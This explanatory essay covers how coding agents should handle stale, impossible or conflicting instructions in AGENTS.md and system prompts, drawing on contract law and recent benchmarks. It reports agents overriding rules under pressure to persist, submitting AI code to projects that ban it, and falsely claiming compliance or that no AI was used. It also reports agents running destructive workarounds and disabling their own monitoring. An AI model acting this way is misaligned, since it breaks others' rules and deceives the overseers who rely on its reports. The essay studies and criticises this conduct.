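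A harness can do part of this work before the session starts. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a script that checks recent commits and warns the agent when source files have changed but their documentation hasn't. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of one set of rules for coding agents, suggests that a model shouldn't rely on reading the files alone, because a single audit by a model missed half of the mismatches between documents and code. Such audits also miss most of the mismatches that only the Git history reveals.

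Course of performance depends on the other party knowing about the conduct, so a module that an agent wrote and someone merged unread is weak evidence of what the maintainers want. Express terms also outweigh conduct, so no amount of logging can make "print()" mean logging. The Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods in nearly every American state, avoids this second problem by letting conduct show that a party has waived or changed a term. That fits the stale line better, because the maintainers abandoned the rule, rather than reinterpreting it, and forgot to delete the line.

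A stated reason can settle the question without dates. If the line read "Use print() for progress messages, so that users can pipe them into other programs", the agent could check whether the new feature produces output for users. The existing logging might serve another purpose, in which case the file and the code wouldn't conflict.

### Rules that everyone breaks

Some legal systems let a law lapse through long disuse, a doctrine called desuetude. In Scotland it applies to Acts of the old Scottish Parliament and requires a contrary practice as well as long neglect. American courts mostly reject it. In *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953), the Supreme Court held that an 1873 law against racial discrimination in restaurants was still in force, even though the authorities hadn't enforced it for decades.

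That case shows why it is dangerous to assume a rule no longer applies because people ignore it. They may ignore it because it has become pointless, or because breaking it is convenient. A rule against logging customers' email addresses still applies even if three modules log them.

West Virginia is an exception among the American states, and its highest court set out useful conditions in *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz* (1992). The law must forbid something that is wrong only because the law forbids it. People must have broken it openly and widely for a long time, and the authorities must have conspicuously declined to enforce it. A print rule can meet all three conditions, because there is nothing inherently wrong with logging, every module uses it, and the maintainers approved those modules. The rule about email addresses fails the first condition, no matter how many modules break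 it.

Desuetude, the doctrine that a law can lapse through long disuse, is useful to courts partly because legislatures rarely repeal old laws. A maintainer can delete an outdated instruction in a minute, so an agent that disregards one should always report it.

### Writing the progress message

The agent should check whether the example file's print instruction or the project's logging code changed more recently. If the logging code is newer, the agent should use logging in the new feature and propose a correction to the instruction. If the instruction is newer, it should use print in new code. Either way, it should leave existing modules alone unless the user asks to convert them.

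When there is no history to consult, the agent can ask a user who is present. If it is working alone, it has to guess from how uniform the code is. If every module uses only logging, the instruction to use print is more likely to be stale than new, because a migration usually converts some modules soon after it starts, while a stale instruction can remain until somebody notices it. The agent should then match the code and mention the conflict. If the modules are mixed, a migration is more plausible, and the agent should follow the file.

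A user could put this into a personal instruction file:

```
If an instruction file and the code disagree about a coding convention,
check which changed last and follow the newer one in new code.
Leave existing code as it is, and report the mismatch.
This does not apply to rules about security, privacy or testing.
```

Nobody has tested this version, and it requires more of the agent than Xu and Wu's sentence does. Their sentence is well supported for files that really are out of date. A team midway through a migration can save the agent from guessing with a line such as "Use logging in new code, even where older modules still use print". Zhu's results suggest that agents would follow such a line almost every time.

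## Gemini CLI's explain-first and three-line rules: terms that cannot all be met

Some instructions seem to leave an agent no way to follow them all. Mason reported such a pair in Gemini CLI's system prompt. "Explain Before Acting" requires a one-sentence explanation before every tool call, while "Minimal Output" requires fewer than three lines of output and bans "mechanical tool-use narration". Mason concluded that no agent can obey both on a task that takes several tool calls.

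On a strict reading, an agent can follow both rules only if it makes no more than one tool call. Fewer than three lines means at most two, which leaves one line to explain the call and one for the answer. Even a small bug fix usually takes a search, an edit and a test run.

### What the wording allows

The conflict is less clear in the prompt's own words. *System Instructions of Gemini CLI as on 29-07-2025* (ksprashu, 2025) reproduces an earlier version, in which the rule is to "aim for" fewer than three lines of text "per response whenever practical", not counting tool use or generated code. The next rule puts clarity ahead of brevity for essential explanations.

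"Aim for" sets a target rather than a limit, and "whenever practical" allows for tasks that need more. The conflict may also disappear, depending on what "per response" means. The harness sends the model a new request after each round of tool calls, so a task with eight successive calls produces at least eight model responses, and one sentence in each is well under three lines. But a user might more naturally count everything between two of their own messages as one response, in which case eight sentences are too many unless brevity was impractical.

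The ban on narration also permits some narration, because it covers only the "mechanical" kind. Under the canon against surplus words, a reader should assume that word has an effect. "I will now call the search tool" is mechanical because the user can already see the call. "The timeout is probably set in config.py, so I'll look there first" satisfies both rules because it gives a reason in one line.

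The prompt's own examples fit this relaxed reading. In one, the user wants a file refactored, and the model writes two sentences about its approach before the first tool call and later presents a four-step plan well over two lines long.

The July version, which requires an explanation only before commands that change files or the system, isn't the text that Mason studied. NTaylorMullen (2026), in *feat(core): overhaul system prompt for rigor, integrity, and intent alignment*, rewrote the prompt for Gemini 3 models in February 2026 and kept the old one for other models. Mason's text dates from the same month. He assembled it from the program's source code with every optional section switched on, so it may not match what any one user's agent received. He also paraphrases the explain-first rule, whose exact wording may contain exceptions. An agent could obey both rules if the February text kept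 the July qualifiers, but if it had none, Mason is right about any task with more than one tool call.

Even then, the agent could come close to obeying both rules. One sentence, such as "I'll find where the timeout is set and read its tests", can cover several searches, and a second can cover the edit and the test run. This serves most of each rule's purpose, which is presumably to let the user follow the work without reading much.

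The July prompt's rule against summarising changes unless the user asks matters more for this report because, taken literally, it would leave an agent nowhere to mention that it had skipped a step in the project's instruction file. But the same prompt also requires the model to state in one or two sentences when it can't fulfil a request. The agent should report a step it couldn't carry out there, and two lines are enough to do so.

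### A document that no longer exists

For 24 days in 2026, an AGENTS.md in the Codex repository had an instruction to update a document that the maintainers had already deleted, which no agent could do however generously it read the instruction. Xu and Wu also describe a file from Supabase, a database platform, that listed version 18 of React, a library for building interfaces, for 13 days after the team had moved its dashboard to version 19. An agent can follow that line, but the code it writes can be outdated.

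Xu and Wu distinguish rules, such as running the tests before a commit, from descriptions of the code, which a model can check for itself. The line about the deleted document is a rule that depends on a description, because it assumes the document exists. "Run make verify before finishing" likewise assumes there is a target called verify. An agent can check such assumptions without questioning the maintainer's right to make the rule.

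The agent can run `git log --diff-filter=D` with the document's path to find the commit that deleted it. If the commit message names a replacement, the agent can update that. Otherwise it should leave the documentation alone and report that the instruction refers to a deleted document. Either is better than restoring the document from Git and updating it, which would match the instruction's wording but undo a decision the maintainers made later.

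### How contract law excuses a promise

In 1861, Taylor hired a London music hall for four days of concerts, and the hall burned down before the first one. Neither side was to blame, and the contract didn't mention fire. The court held in *Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863) that the agreement had depended all along on the hall's continued existence, so neither side had to perform. Taylor could not recover the money he had spent on preparations.

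Section 261 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts states the modern American version. A duty ends if a later event makes performance impracticable, the contract was based on the assumption that the event wouldn't happen, and the party who owes the duty didn't cause it. "Impracticable" is broader than "impossible" and includes extreme and unreasonable cost, but a task that is merely harder or more expensive than expected doesn't qualify, so an agent would still have to run a required test suite that takes twenty minutes.

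The condition about fault applies to coding agents. Suppose an agent tidying the Makefile removes the verify target because nothing seems to use it, then reads that it must run `make verify`. It has no excuse and should put the target back.

Section 266 covers performance that was impracticable from the start. If the party had no reason to know this, the duty never arises. Instruction files can contain such lines too, for example if a generator drafted the file and included a plausible command that the project never had. Knowing whether a command ever worked mainly helps the agent decide where to look. If it once worked, its history may show what replaced it, but if it never did, the agent has only its name and the surrounding lines.

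Often only part of a job is impossible. Under section 270, a party must still do the rest if what remains is substantial, taking into account any reasonable substitute the party has a duty to provide. Under a similar rule in the Uniform Commercial Code, if the agreed type of carrier becomes unavailable but a commercially reasonable substitute exists, the seller must offer it and the buyer must accept it. An agent that can't run `make verify` but can run the same checks separately is in much the same position.

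Under section 184, a court can also sever a term that public policy makes unenforceable and enforce the rest of the contract, provided the term wasn't essential to the exchange and the party seeking enforcement hasn't engaged in serious misconduct. An agent should likewise keep following the rest of AGENTS.md when one command no longer works. Severance helps less with Gemini CLI's rules, because neither is defective by itself and dropping either would end the conflict. It is better to keep part of both, as with the grouped explanations, than to discard one.

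An agent that can't follow an instruction isn't always free to carry on without it. Contract lawyers distinguish a duty from a condition, which is an event that must occur before some other performance is due. Under section 271, impracticability excuses a condition only if the condition was not a material part of the exchange and insisting on it would cause a forfeiture. In "Run make verify before deploying", the check is plainly material, because its purpose is to keep unchecked code away from users. If the agent can't run the check, it shouldn't deploy. If the instruction is "Run make verify before finishing", the agent can still finish an ordinary edit, because someone will be able to review or reverse it and no maintainer wants a missing target to stop the agent from ever finishing.

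### Who answers for a faulty instruction

In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), a builder agreed to build a dry dock for the Navy, and the Navy's plans required him to relocate a sewer first. He followed the plans exactly. About a year later, during heavy rain and a high tide, the new sewer burst and flooded the site. A dam that the plans didn't show had diverted extra water into the sewer. The Supreme Court held that an owner who supplies detailed plans is responsible for their defects, even if the contract also tells the builder to check them.

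A builder can't rely on this to exploit a mistake that anyone would notice. In *Beacon Construction v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims held that a bidder who finds an obvious omission or conflict must consult the government before trying to "bridge the crevasse in his own favor". Otherwise a bidder could keep quiet, win the contract with a low bid, and later charge extra for the missing work.

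These two cases divide responsibility sensibly for instruction files. If `make verify` runs but skips half its checks without reporting it, the maintainer is responsible for the gap. If the command produces an error, the agent knows something is wrong. An agent that then skips the command without saying so resolves the defect in its own favour, because skipping is the quickest way to finish.

The analogy to contract law starts to fail here, because contract law is mainly about who bears a loss, while a coding agent bears no loss and has to decide what to do next. In *Taylor v. Caldwell*, the court decided who would pay for a concert series that could no longer take place, and didn't have to say where to hold the concerts instead. Mason also describes prompts as contracts, but only in the sense that they need orderly interpretation, and expressly leaves out legal remedies.

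An agent can also report a defect far more easily than a builder can. A bidder's question may delay the bid, and the answer may help competitors, whereas an agent only has to add a sentence to its summary. That sentence may also help people outside the current session. The music hall fire ended one contract, but a defective instruction affects every session until someone corrects it. At ten sessions a day, a defective line left in place for 24 days would affect 240 sessions.

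### Fuller on commanding the impossible

Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a rule demanding the impossible fails as law, because law exists to guide what people do and nobody can be guided by a rule they cannot follow. He listed eight ways an attempt to make law can fail, including making rules that are secret, unintelligible, contradictory or impossible to obey. He thought that a complete failure in any one of these ways produces something that shouldn't be called a legal system.

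H.L.A. Hart objected in a review that Fuller had mistaken principles of effective lawmaking for morality, since even a poisoner has principles of good craftsmanship. The objection matters little for instruction files, because maintainers want theirs to be effective. The more relevant limit is that Fuller was writing about whole legal systems, which can survive an occasional impossible rule. Likewise, an AGENTS.md remains valid when one of its commands no longer works.

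Fuller also saw that an official enforcing an impossible rule must choose between punishing someone for what they couldn't help and overlooking the violation, which weakens respect for the other rules. Code reviewers can end up overlooking violations too. Once they have accepted a dozen changes without `make verify`, they may stop noticing whether agents ran the other checks.

The line between impossible and very difficult instructions isn't sharp. Fuller compared the lawmaker with a teacher who deliberately sets more work than the pupils can manage and can praise them for getting halfway. "Cover every branch of the code with tests" may be that kind of instruction. The agent should do as much as it reasonably can and report how far it got, because partial coverage is still useful.

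### Which rules models give up

A set of rules can also be compatible but nearly impossible to follow in full. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, had 15 models write short texts under as many as twelve constraints, such as an exact word count or a banned letter, and used programs to check the results. With eight compatible constraints, models met about 41% of the individual constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of the texts. GPT-5.5 did best, but even it fell below half once there were seven constraints. Newer models have since replaced these, and most coding rules are easier to follow than a ban on a common letter.

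The study also included 444 probes that no text could satisfy. Each came with a proof. In one, the text had to avoid the letter "e" and include the word "telephone". The clearest contradictions produced consistent preferences:

| Contradiction | Usually kept | Usually dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Required words contain a banned letter | The words (73–100%) | The letter ban (0–7%) |
| Text must contain numbers but no digits | The digit ban (84–91%) | The required numbers (0–4%) |
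| Sentence lengths must alternate and also grow | Alternation (56%) | Growth (0–7%) |

In the first row, models met a requirement and broke a prohibition, and in the second they did the reverse. Vasileva suggests that a word to include is more concrete than a letter to avoid, and that leaving digits out is easier than putting numbers in. These explanations are plausible, but they were made after seeing the results and don't give a general rule for predicting which of two instructions a coding agent will drop. Nothing in the prompts indicated which constraint mattered more, so the models' preferences can't reflect importance.

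Dropping one constraint didn't guarantee success with the other. In one probe, models had to avoid the letter "r" while solving an ordering puzzle about animals such as rabbits and ravens. They solved the puzzle in 33% of cases and avoided the letter in 7%, so most attempts failed at both. Only three probes were of this type.

In 389 of the 444 probes, models faced many constraints that couldn't all be met, rather than a direct clash between two. They tended to meet the easy constraints and break the demanding ones. Across all the impossible probes, they obeyed a ban on a particular word 92.7% of the time and met an exact word count 3.2% of the time. If coding agents behave similarly, an agent given more rules than it can meet would follow the simple style rules and skip the laborious checks, which may matter more to the maintainer.

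The programs scored only the answer itself, so a model that warned the user about the contradiction got no credit for the warning. The survival rates therefore don't measure how often models told users what they had dropped.

### Whether they stop, and whether they mention it

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did look at disclosure, using 18 models and a simulated user on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. When a user's requirements couldn't all be met, most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and offered a workable alternative, with exceptions among the smaller ones. Qwen models, and especially Google models, more often changed or broke a requirement without making that clear. The Google models were Gemini 3.7 Flash and three Gemma models, so the finding may not extend to larger Gemini models. Another model assigned the labels, and it agreed with the human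 majority on 83.5% of a test set.

Song and colleagues also had the models describe their own habits, and the descriptions matched the most common observed behaviour on only about half the points compared. A maintainer who wants to know whether an agent will report a dead instruction is therefore better off putting one in a test project and watching what happens than asking the agent.

Recognising that a task is impossible seems to be harder than explaining a conflict between stated requirements. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, ran several models on solvable tasks, found the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them. This produced 1,036 tasks, most of them impossible, as human checkers confirmed for 94% of a sample. Nine models judged whether each task was feasible before starting it. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead in 23.5% of cases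 and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B went ahead with impossible tasks least often, but they also completed the fewest solvable ones, so their low rates may partly come from giving up more readily. Dividing the work between a planning agent and an executing agent helped more, cutting the average rate of wrongly going ahead from 54.6% to 17.5%.

Working around an impossible step can do more damage than leaving it undone. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operated a desktop computer through its screen, and some of the tasks were contradictory or impossible. One required a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, which is disk space used as extra memory. When the ordinary settings failed, agents tried powerful terminal commands, some of which left the virtual machine unable to start. On average, the nine models pursued the contradictory or impossible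 goals in 87.4% of tasks. The risk of an overly determined workaround remains, but that figure is a poor guide to ordinary use because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked such behaviour, and the models are now old.

Agents' standing instructions may add to that risk. Mason found that the prompts for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all tell the model both to persist until the task is done and to ask before acting on unclear requests. These instructions are compatible if persisting means finishing everything that can still be done, rather than forcing a way past every obstacle.

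An agent can also work around a defect in its instructions without reporting it. In *RealCLI* (2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, an agent should point out a contradiction "rather than silently guessing". Whether an agent does so may depend partly on what its instructions tell it to report. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Codex almost never mentioned conflicts between the file and the code, but it did so in every run when a sentence in the user's own file told it to. A similar sentence might get agents to report a missing make target, although the experiment covered only coding conventions.

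### The missing make verify

Suppose an agent has fixed a timeout bug in the specimen project and reaches the instruction "Run make verify before finishing". It should run the command even if it suspects that the target no longer exists, because trying takes almost no time. If the target is missing, the usual error is "No rule to make target 'verify'". The same message appears if the agent is in the wrong folder, so it should check its folder before concluding that the target is gone.

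A missing target can also look like success if the project contains a file or folder called `verify`, because `make` then reports that there is nothing to be done and exits without an error. An agent that checks only the exit status would conclude that its work had passed. If the target exists but the checks fail, the agent can still follow the instruction, and it has to fix the problem or report the failure.

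Once the agent knows the target is missing, it should find out what the target used to do. `git log -S"verify:" -- Makefile` lists the commits that added or removed that text, and the old recipe shows which programs the target ran.

| What the history shows | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The maintainers renamed the target | Run it under the new name |
| They removed it but kept the programs it called | Run those programs separately |
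| They moved the checks to a server that tests each pull request | Run what works locally and leave the rest to the server |
| They dropped the checks on purpose | Run only the checks that other instructions require |
| The target never existed | Run the project's usual linter and tests |

The agent shouldn't rebuild the deleted `verify` target, because the user asked for a bug fix and the maintainers may have had a reason for the deletion. An agent under pressure to comply could also write an empty recipe, so that `make verify` always succeeds without checking anything. That would satisfy the instruction's wording but mislead the next person who relies on it.

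This doesn't justify interrupting the user, since the substitute checks take little effort and do no harm. But if the next step were to deploy the code or change a live database, the agent should ask first, and leave that step undone if nobody is available.

The final message has to distinguish what the instruction file required from what the agent did. "All checks passed" would be misleading even if every substitute check succeeded, because a reader would assume that `make verify` was among them. A better report could be this short:

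```
Fixed the timeout in client.py. The linter and full test suite pass.
"make verify" no longer exists (removed in 4f2a91c), so I ran its old steps. Update AGENTS.md?
```

This would fit even under Gemini CLI's limit on output. If the maintainer accepts the correction, later sessions won't need to repeat the search.

The maintainer can also write an instruction that still works after the next reorganisation. Government contract law separates design specifications, which dictate how to do the work, from performance specifications, which state the result and leave the method to the contractor. *Spearin* protects builders who follow design specifications. "Run make verify" is a design specification, and it fails if the `verify` target is removed. "Before finishing, check formatting, types and tests; `make verify` runs all three" also states the result, so an agent that finds the target missing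 still knows what to check.

The project's automated tests can catch the problem earlier by including `make -n verify`, which normally lists the target's commands without running them. This check fails as soon as someone deletes the target, unless a file or folder is also named `verify`, so whoever deleted it can correct AGENTS.md in the same commit.

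## Contribution bans: rules an agent has read and sets aside

An agent can always obey a ban, because it only has to stop, whereas it can't run a make target that no longer exists. Some open-source projects now ban code written by AI because coding agents have made plausible patches easy to produce and harder to review. If a user asks an agent to contribute a bug fix to such a project, the agent can't satisfy both the user and the project. In Dang and colleagues' benchmark, agents complied least with rules about AI-assisted contributions, even when they had the rules in a local file.

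### What projects demand of coding agents

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, read the AI policies of 102 open-source communities and hand-coded 455 norms. They concentrated on four types of rule: bans on AI-written contributions, requirements to disclose AI help, required checks before submission, and steps reserved for a human.

Their benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, consists of 106 real issues from 49 of these projects' repositories, all simple bugs. The agent gets the issue and a copy of the repository from just before the maintainers fixed it. It has to produce commits and a description for a pull request, which stand in for a real submission. Each of four agents worked under several conditions:

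- **Unaided.** The agent gets the repository as it was.
- **Reminder.** One extra sentence in AGENTS.md tells the agent that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the project's policy.
- **Quotation.** AGENTS.md contains the exact wording of the rule.
- **Correction.** After an unaided run that broke the rule, the agent gets one message that names the broken clause and asks it to fix the submission.

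Unaided agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), not counting projects whose rule was already in a file that the harness loads. In 242 of the 248 violations, the agent had never opened the policy, so it broke a rule it didn't know about rather than setting one aside. The quotation and correction conditions are better evidence of what agents do with a rule they have seen.

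| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI help | Unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| | Quotation | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| | Correction | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Run required checks | Unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| | Quotation | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| | Correction | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Don't contribute AI code | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
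| | Quotation | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| | Correction | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |

The correction rows include runs that had complied from the start. The reminder had little effect, except that it made the two Codex agents disclose more often. Quoting the rule made three of the four agents disclose more often but had almost no effect on whether they ran the checks. A direct correction worked for both rules, although GPT-5.3-Codex often named the wrong company's model in its disclosure.

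By contrast, when AGENTS.md quoted the ban, agents refused in only 3 of 116 runs, all by GPT-5.5. They withdrew a finished contribution in 13 of 117 runs when a correction told them to. Without a correction, no agent left a human-only step to a human. After one, only DeepSeek did, in three of nine runs. Each agent had only nine or ten valid runs on that type of rule, so the true rates could be much higher.

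### Stopping is harder than adding a step

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work and resist instructions to undo it. That describes the corrections well, but it can't explain the quotations, because an agent that finds the ban in AGENTS.md at the start of a session has nothing to undo yet and still goes ahead. A simpler explanation for both results is that an agent can disclose AI help or run a check and still finish the task, but it can't finish the task if it obeys a ban.

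They also suggest that stronger models are more stubborn, because GPT-5.5 withdrew in none of 30 corrected runs and GPT-5.3-Codex withdrew in only two. But a difference of two runs could easily be chance, and GPT-5.5 was the only agent that ever refused when it saw the ban in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

A run counted as a refusal only if the agent said it was declining because the project doesn't accept AI contributions. An agent that wrote the fix and warned the user not to submit it would probably have failed, although a ban on contributions doesn't stop users from fixing their own copies. Still, some agents ticked a box in the pull request form stating that nobody had used AI, which isn't allowed under any reading of a contribution policy.

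The AGENTS.md website gives chat messages priority over the file, but that doesn't justify ignoring the ban either. A request like "Fix this issue" doesn't mention the ban, and a user has no authority to waive another project's rules about what it accepts.

### A rule between the agent and its goal

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent can do most of a task but has to break a rule to finish it. Its 97 scenarios involve office work in seven invented organisations. For example, an agent might have to send a batch of payments when one still needs a second signature. The user can't lift the rule, and nobody who can is available, so the agent can either stop slightly short of the goal and report back, or break the rule.

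In one version of each scenario, the rule is in an internal document that the task points to. In another, the user states the same rule in the request. A control version has no such rule and permits the action. Lee and colleagues ran both rule versions with and without "persistence", meaning instructions to finish the job and up to six automatic messages telling the agent to continue after it stopped. Those messages stated that they didn't come from the user. The tests covered 12 open-weight models and 13,968 runs.

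Without persistence, agents broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it was in a document and 4.7% when the user stated it. Persistence raised these rates to 43.6% and 8.5%. In half of the cases where an agent broke the rule only with persistence, it did so before any automatic message arrived, so the opening instruction to finish was enough. This matters for coding agents because the system prompts of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all tell the model to persist, as Mason found.

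Individual models differed widely from the averages. Without persistence, six of the models broke the document's rule in 50 to 66% of runs, and the other six in 0.5 to 6.2%. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. GLM 5.3 took the same action in 94.3% of the control runs, where nothing forbade it, so a model can respect these limits without refusing legitimate work. The study included no proprietary models, so it gives no direct figures for Claude or GPT-6.

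Very few of the violations happened because the agent hadn't seen the rule. In 98.3% of the 1,016 violations of a document's rule with persistence, the rule had appeared in the agent's input before the agent used any of the work tools. In a smaller sample of 98 cases, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting in 87. Not every violation was deliberate, however. A model judged 178 violations from the transcripts and found that in 37 of them the agent broke the rule by mistake or during what it meant as a test.

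Both studies tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. It broke a document's rule in only 5.7% of its Unfinished-Bench runs without persistence, yet never refused a banned contribution when AGENTS.md quoted the ban. The comparison is loose because the studies used different harnesses and tasks, but it is consistent with the idea that agents follow a limit more readily when they can still do most of the job. DeepSeek may also give more weight to a missing signature on a payment than to a project's contribution policy.

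Agents ignored nearly all of the quoted bans, even though the bans arrived in the user role, as instruction files and the user's own rules do. The effect of the rule's location may therefore offer little reassurance about instruction files.

### The reasons agents gave

Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify the reasons agents wrote down in those 178 violations, all of which occurred with persistence. An agent could give several reasons.

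| Reason | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| The user's goal | 83% |
| The opening instruction to finish | 42% |
| An automatic message to continue | 37% |
| An exception to the rule applies | 30% |
| The tool allows the action | 23% |
| The person who could approve is away | 20% |
| The tool would block anything wrong | 20% |
| The harm will be small | 19% |

On the same tasks without persistence, the agents had stopped. They cited the rule or the missing approval in 88% of those runs and the user's goal in 9%.

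These shares describe cases where persistence changed the outcome, so they may not hold for agents that would have broken the rule anyway. The reason a model writes may also not be the real cause of what it does. The reasons still show which arguments a model will use to justify breaking a rule, and the most common one is unrelated to the rule.

Purposivism interprets a rule by what its author wanted to achieve. An agent in the middle of a task can easily substitute the user's goal for that purpose, because the user has stated the goal explicitly, while most instruction files don't explain what their rules are for. The agent may then conclude that finishing the task is what everyone wanted. For example, a rule that requires two signatures is presumably there so that a second person checks each payment. The user's wish to send the payment today is not evidence that the check is unnecessary.

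The same mistake can seem more reasonable when the rule is a ban on AI code. An agent might reason that the ban exists to keep out bad patches, so it doesn't apply to a patch that fixes the bug and passes the tests. This resembles the argument for skipping the tests after a README correction, but it fails because the ban is there to save maintainers the work of reviewing a patch to find out whether it is good. Agents seldom submit patches they believe are bad, so if the argument were valid, the ban would cover almost nothing. The maintainers may also have reasons that passing tests can't address, such as doubts about who owns the copyright in generated code.

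### Exception or override

An agent finds an implied exception when it concludes that the author didn't mean the rule to cover a case like this one. If the agent accepts that the rule applies but breaks it because something else seems more important, that is an override. Agency law permits implied exceptions but forbids overrides.

Courts face a similar limit. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the government had spent more than $100 million on a nearly finished dam that would have destroyed the only known home of the snail darter, an endangered fish. The Endangered Species Act prohibited federal agencies from destroying such habitat, and the Supreme Court found no exception for projects already under way. It stopped the dam even though many people thought the result was senseless. The following year Congress, which had the authority to do so, exempted the dam from the law. An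 agent with a finished patch is in much the same position as the dam's builders, because the work it has already done is no evidence that the project's maintainers meant to allow the contribution.

Courts sometimes recognise exceptions that a law's text lacks. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a man had poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. New York's law on wills made no exception for murderers, but the state's highest court refused to let him inherit because it couldn't believe that the legislature had meant to reward the crime. That exception hurt the person relying on the law's wording. An agent's implied exceptions usually help the agent finish its task, which is a good reason for it to examine them more critically.

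One way to tell an exception from an override is to check whether the argument still holds without the task. "No test reads the README" is true whether or not anyone is waiting for the commit, so it can support an exception. Arguments that depend on the task, such as "The user needs this today", can only support overriding the rule. The user's goal, the instructions to finish and the absence of an approver are all arguments of this kind.

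An agent can legitimately argue that an exception to a rule applies, but that argument was wrong in these scenarios. Many of the organisations had an emergency procedure with written conditions, and the tasks never met them. In one run, an agent noted that the exception was for payments the bank had returned, then used it for a payment that only lacked a signature. It then reported that it had followed the documentation. An agent that relies on an exception therefore has to check each condition against the facts.

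The agent can also ask itself whether it would be willing to tell the rule's author about the exception. An agent that has found a real exception loses nothing by reporting it. In the 178 judged violations, 60 final reports falsely claimed that the agent had followed the rule, and only 67 disclosed a violation. These agents may not have been trying to deceive anyone, but a maintainer who relied on their reports would have missed most of the violations. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that, outside benchmarks, agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and one of them then denied it.

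### When the user would want the rule broken

A strict ban on overrides can also cause serious harm. Suppose an instruction file forbids stopping another team's running job without that team's approval, and one night the agent sees a faulty job deleting customer records. Waiting until morning for approval would be wrong, because more records would be lost. Conflicts with minor rules are more common, and many users would be annoyed by an agent that gave up at each one. This is partly why agent makers tell their models to persist.

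The runaway job is a weaker example than it looks, because the other team would want the agent to stop it. The team presumably wrote the rule to protect its work, which the job is destroying. This is an exception the rule's author would accept, like the one for the surgeon in Bologna. Pausing the job would still be safer than killing it, and the agent should tell the team at once.

An agent truly overrides a rule only when the rule's author would object, or when the agent can't tell whether they would. If the user wrote the rule, the agent can ask, and the user can easily waive it. If somebody else wrote it, the user's wishes don't settle whether the agent may break it, even if the agent is certain of them. Every rule in Unfinished-Bench belonged to someone other than the user, so even an accurate guess about what the user wanted would not have justified breaking it.

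If nobody can answer, the agent should leave that part of the task unfinished and report what is missing. This usually just delays the work. Someone can send the last payment tomorrow, after the second signature arrives, but may not be able to recover a payment that should never have gone out. Unfinished-Bench can't measure the overall downside of this policy because it has no scenario in which breaking the rule would have been right.

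Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* puts human control above finishing a task, so a model should fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", September 2026). Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train its models, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. The company asked the public for comments and planned a revised version to guide its models from 2027, so there is no evidence yet that the principle changes what they do.

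If Microsoft does train on it, the principle could address a cause that Yang and colleagues propose, namely that training never rewards a coding agent for stopping. It would do less for the agents that convinced themselves an exception applied, because they wouldn't think they were working around anything and so would see no conflict with the code. Microsoft would also have to teach its models to tell an exception from an override.

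### A bug fix for a project that bans AI code

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a library and open a pull request, and the library's contribution guide bans AI-written code. The agent should look for a contribution policy before it writes anything. The check takes a few seconds, and the agents in RepoComplianceBench seldom abandoned a contribution once they had finished it.

When it finds the ban, the agent should tell the user and not open the pull request. If the user only needs a working copy of the library, the agent can fix the bug there, because the ban covers what people submit. If the user wants the project to have the fix, the agent can explain the cause of the bug so that the user can report it in their own words. The user can ask the maintainers whether the project's definition of AI help also rules out writing a patch from that explanation. If the user insists on submitting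 the agent's patch, the agent should decline to submit it and must not state that nobody used AI.

Maintainers can't count on this behaviour yet. Yang and colleagues advise projects that are serious about their bans to enforce them outside the agent, for example with a bot that closes AI-written pull requests. A bot can easily recognise pull requests that carry Claude Code's default co-author line, but users can turn that line off, and a pull request with a false "no AI" declaration could get through. A user's harness can be more reliable because it can block the command that opens a pull request even if the model issues it, but the project doesn't control the harness.

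The wording of the ban might help a little. Agents add steps more readily than they stop, so a maintainer could give them something to do instead:

```
This project does not accept AI-written code. If a user asks you to
contribute here, tell them about this rule before you write anything,
and offer to explain the bug so that they can report it themselves.
```

Yang and colleagues quoted bans as the projects had written them and didn't test a version like this one. It would be easy to add to their benchmark, which already has about 30 issues from projects that ban AI code.
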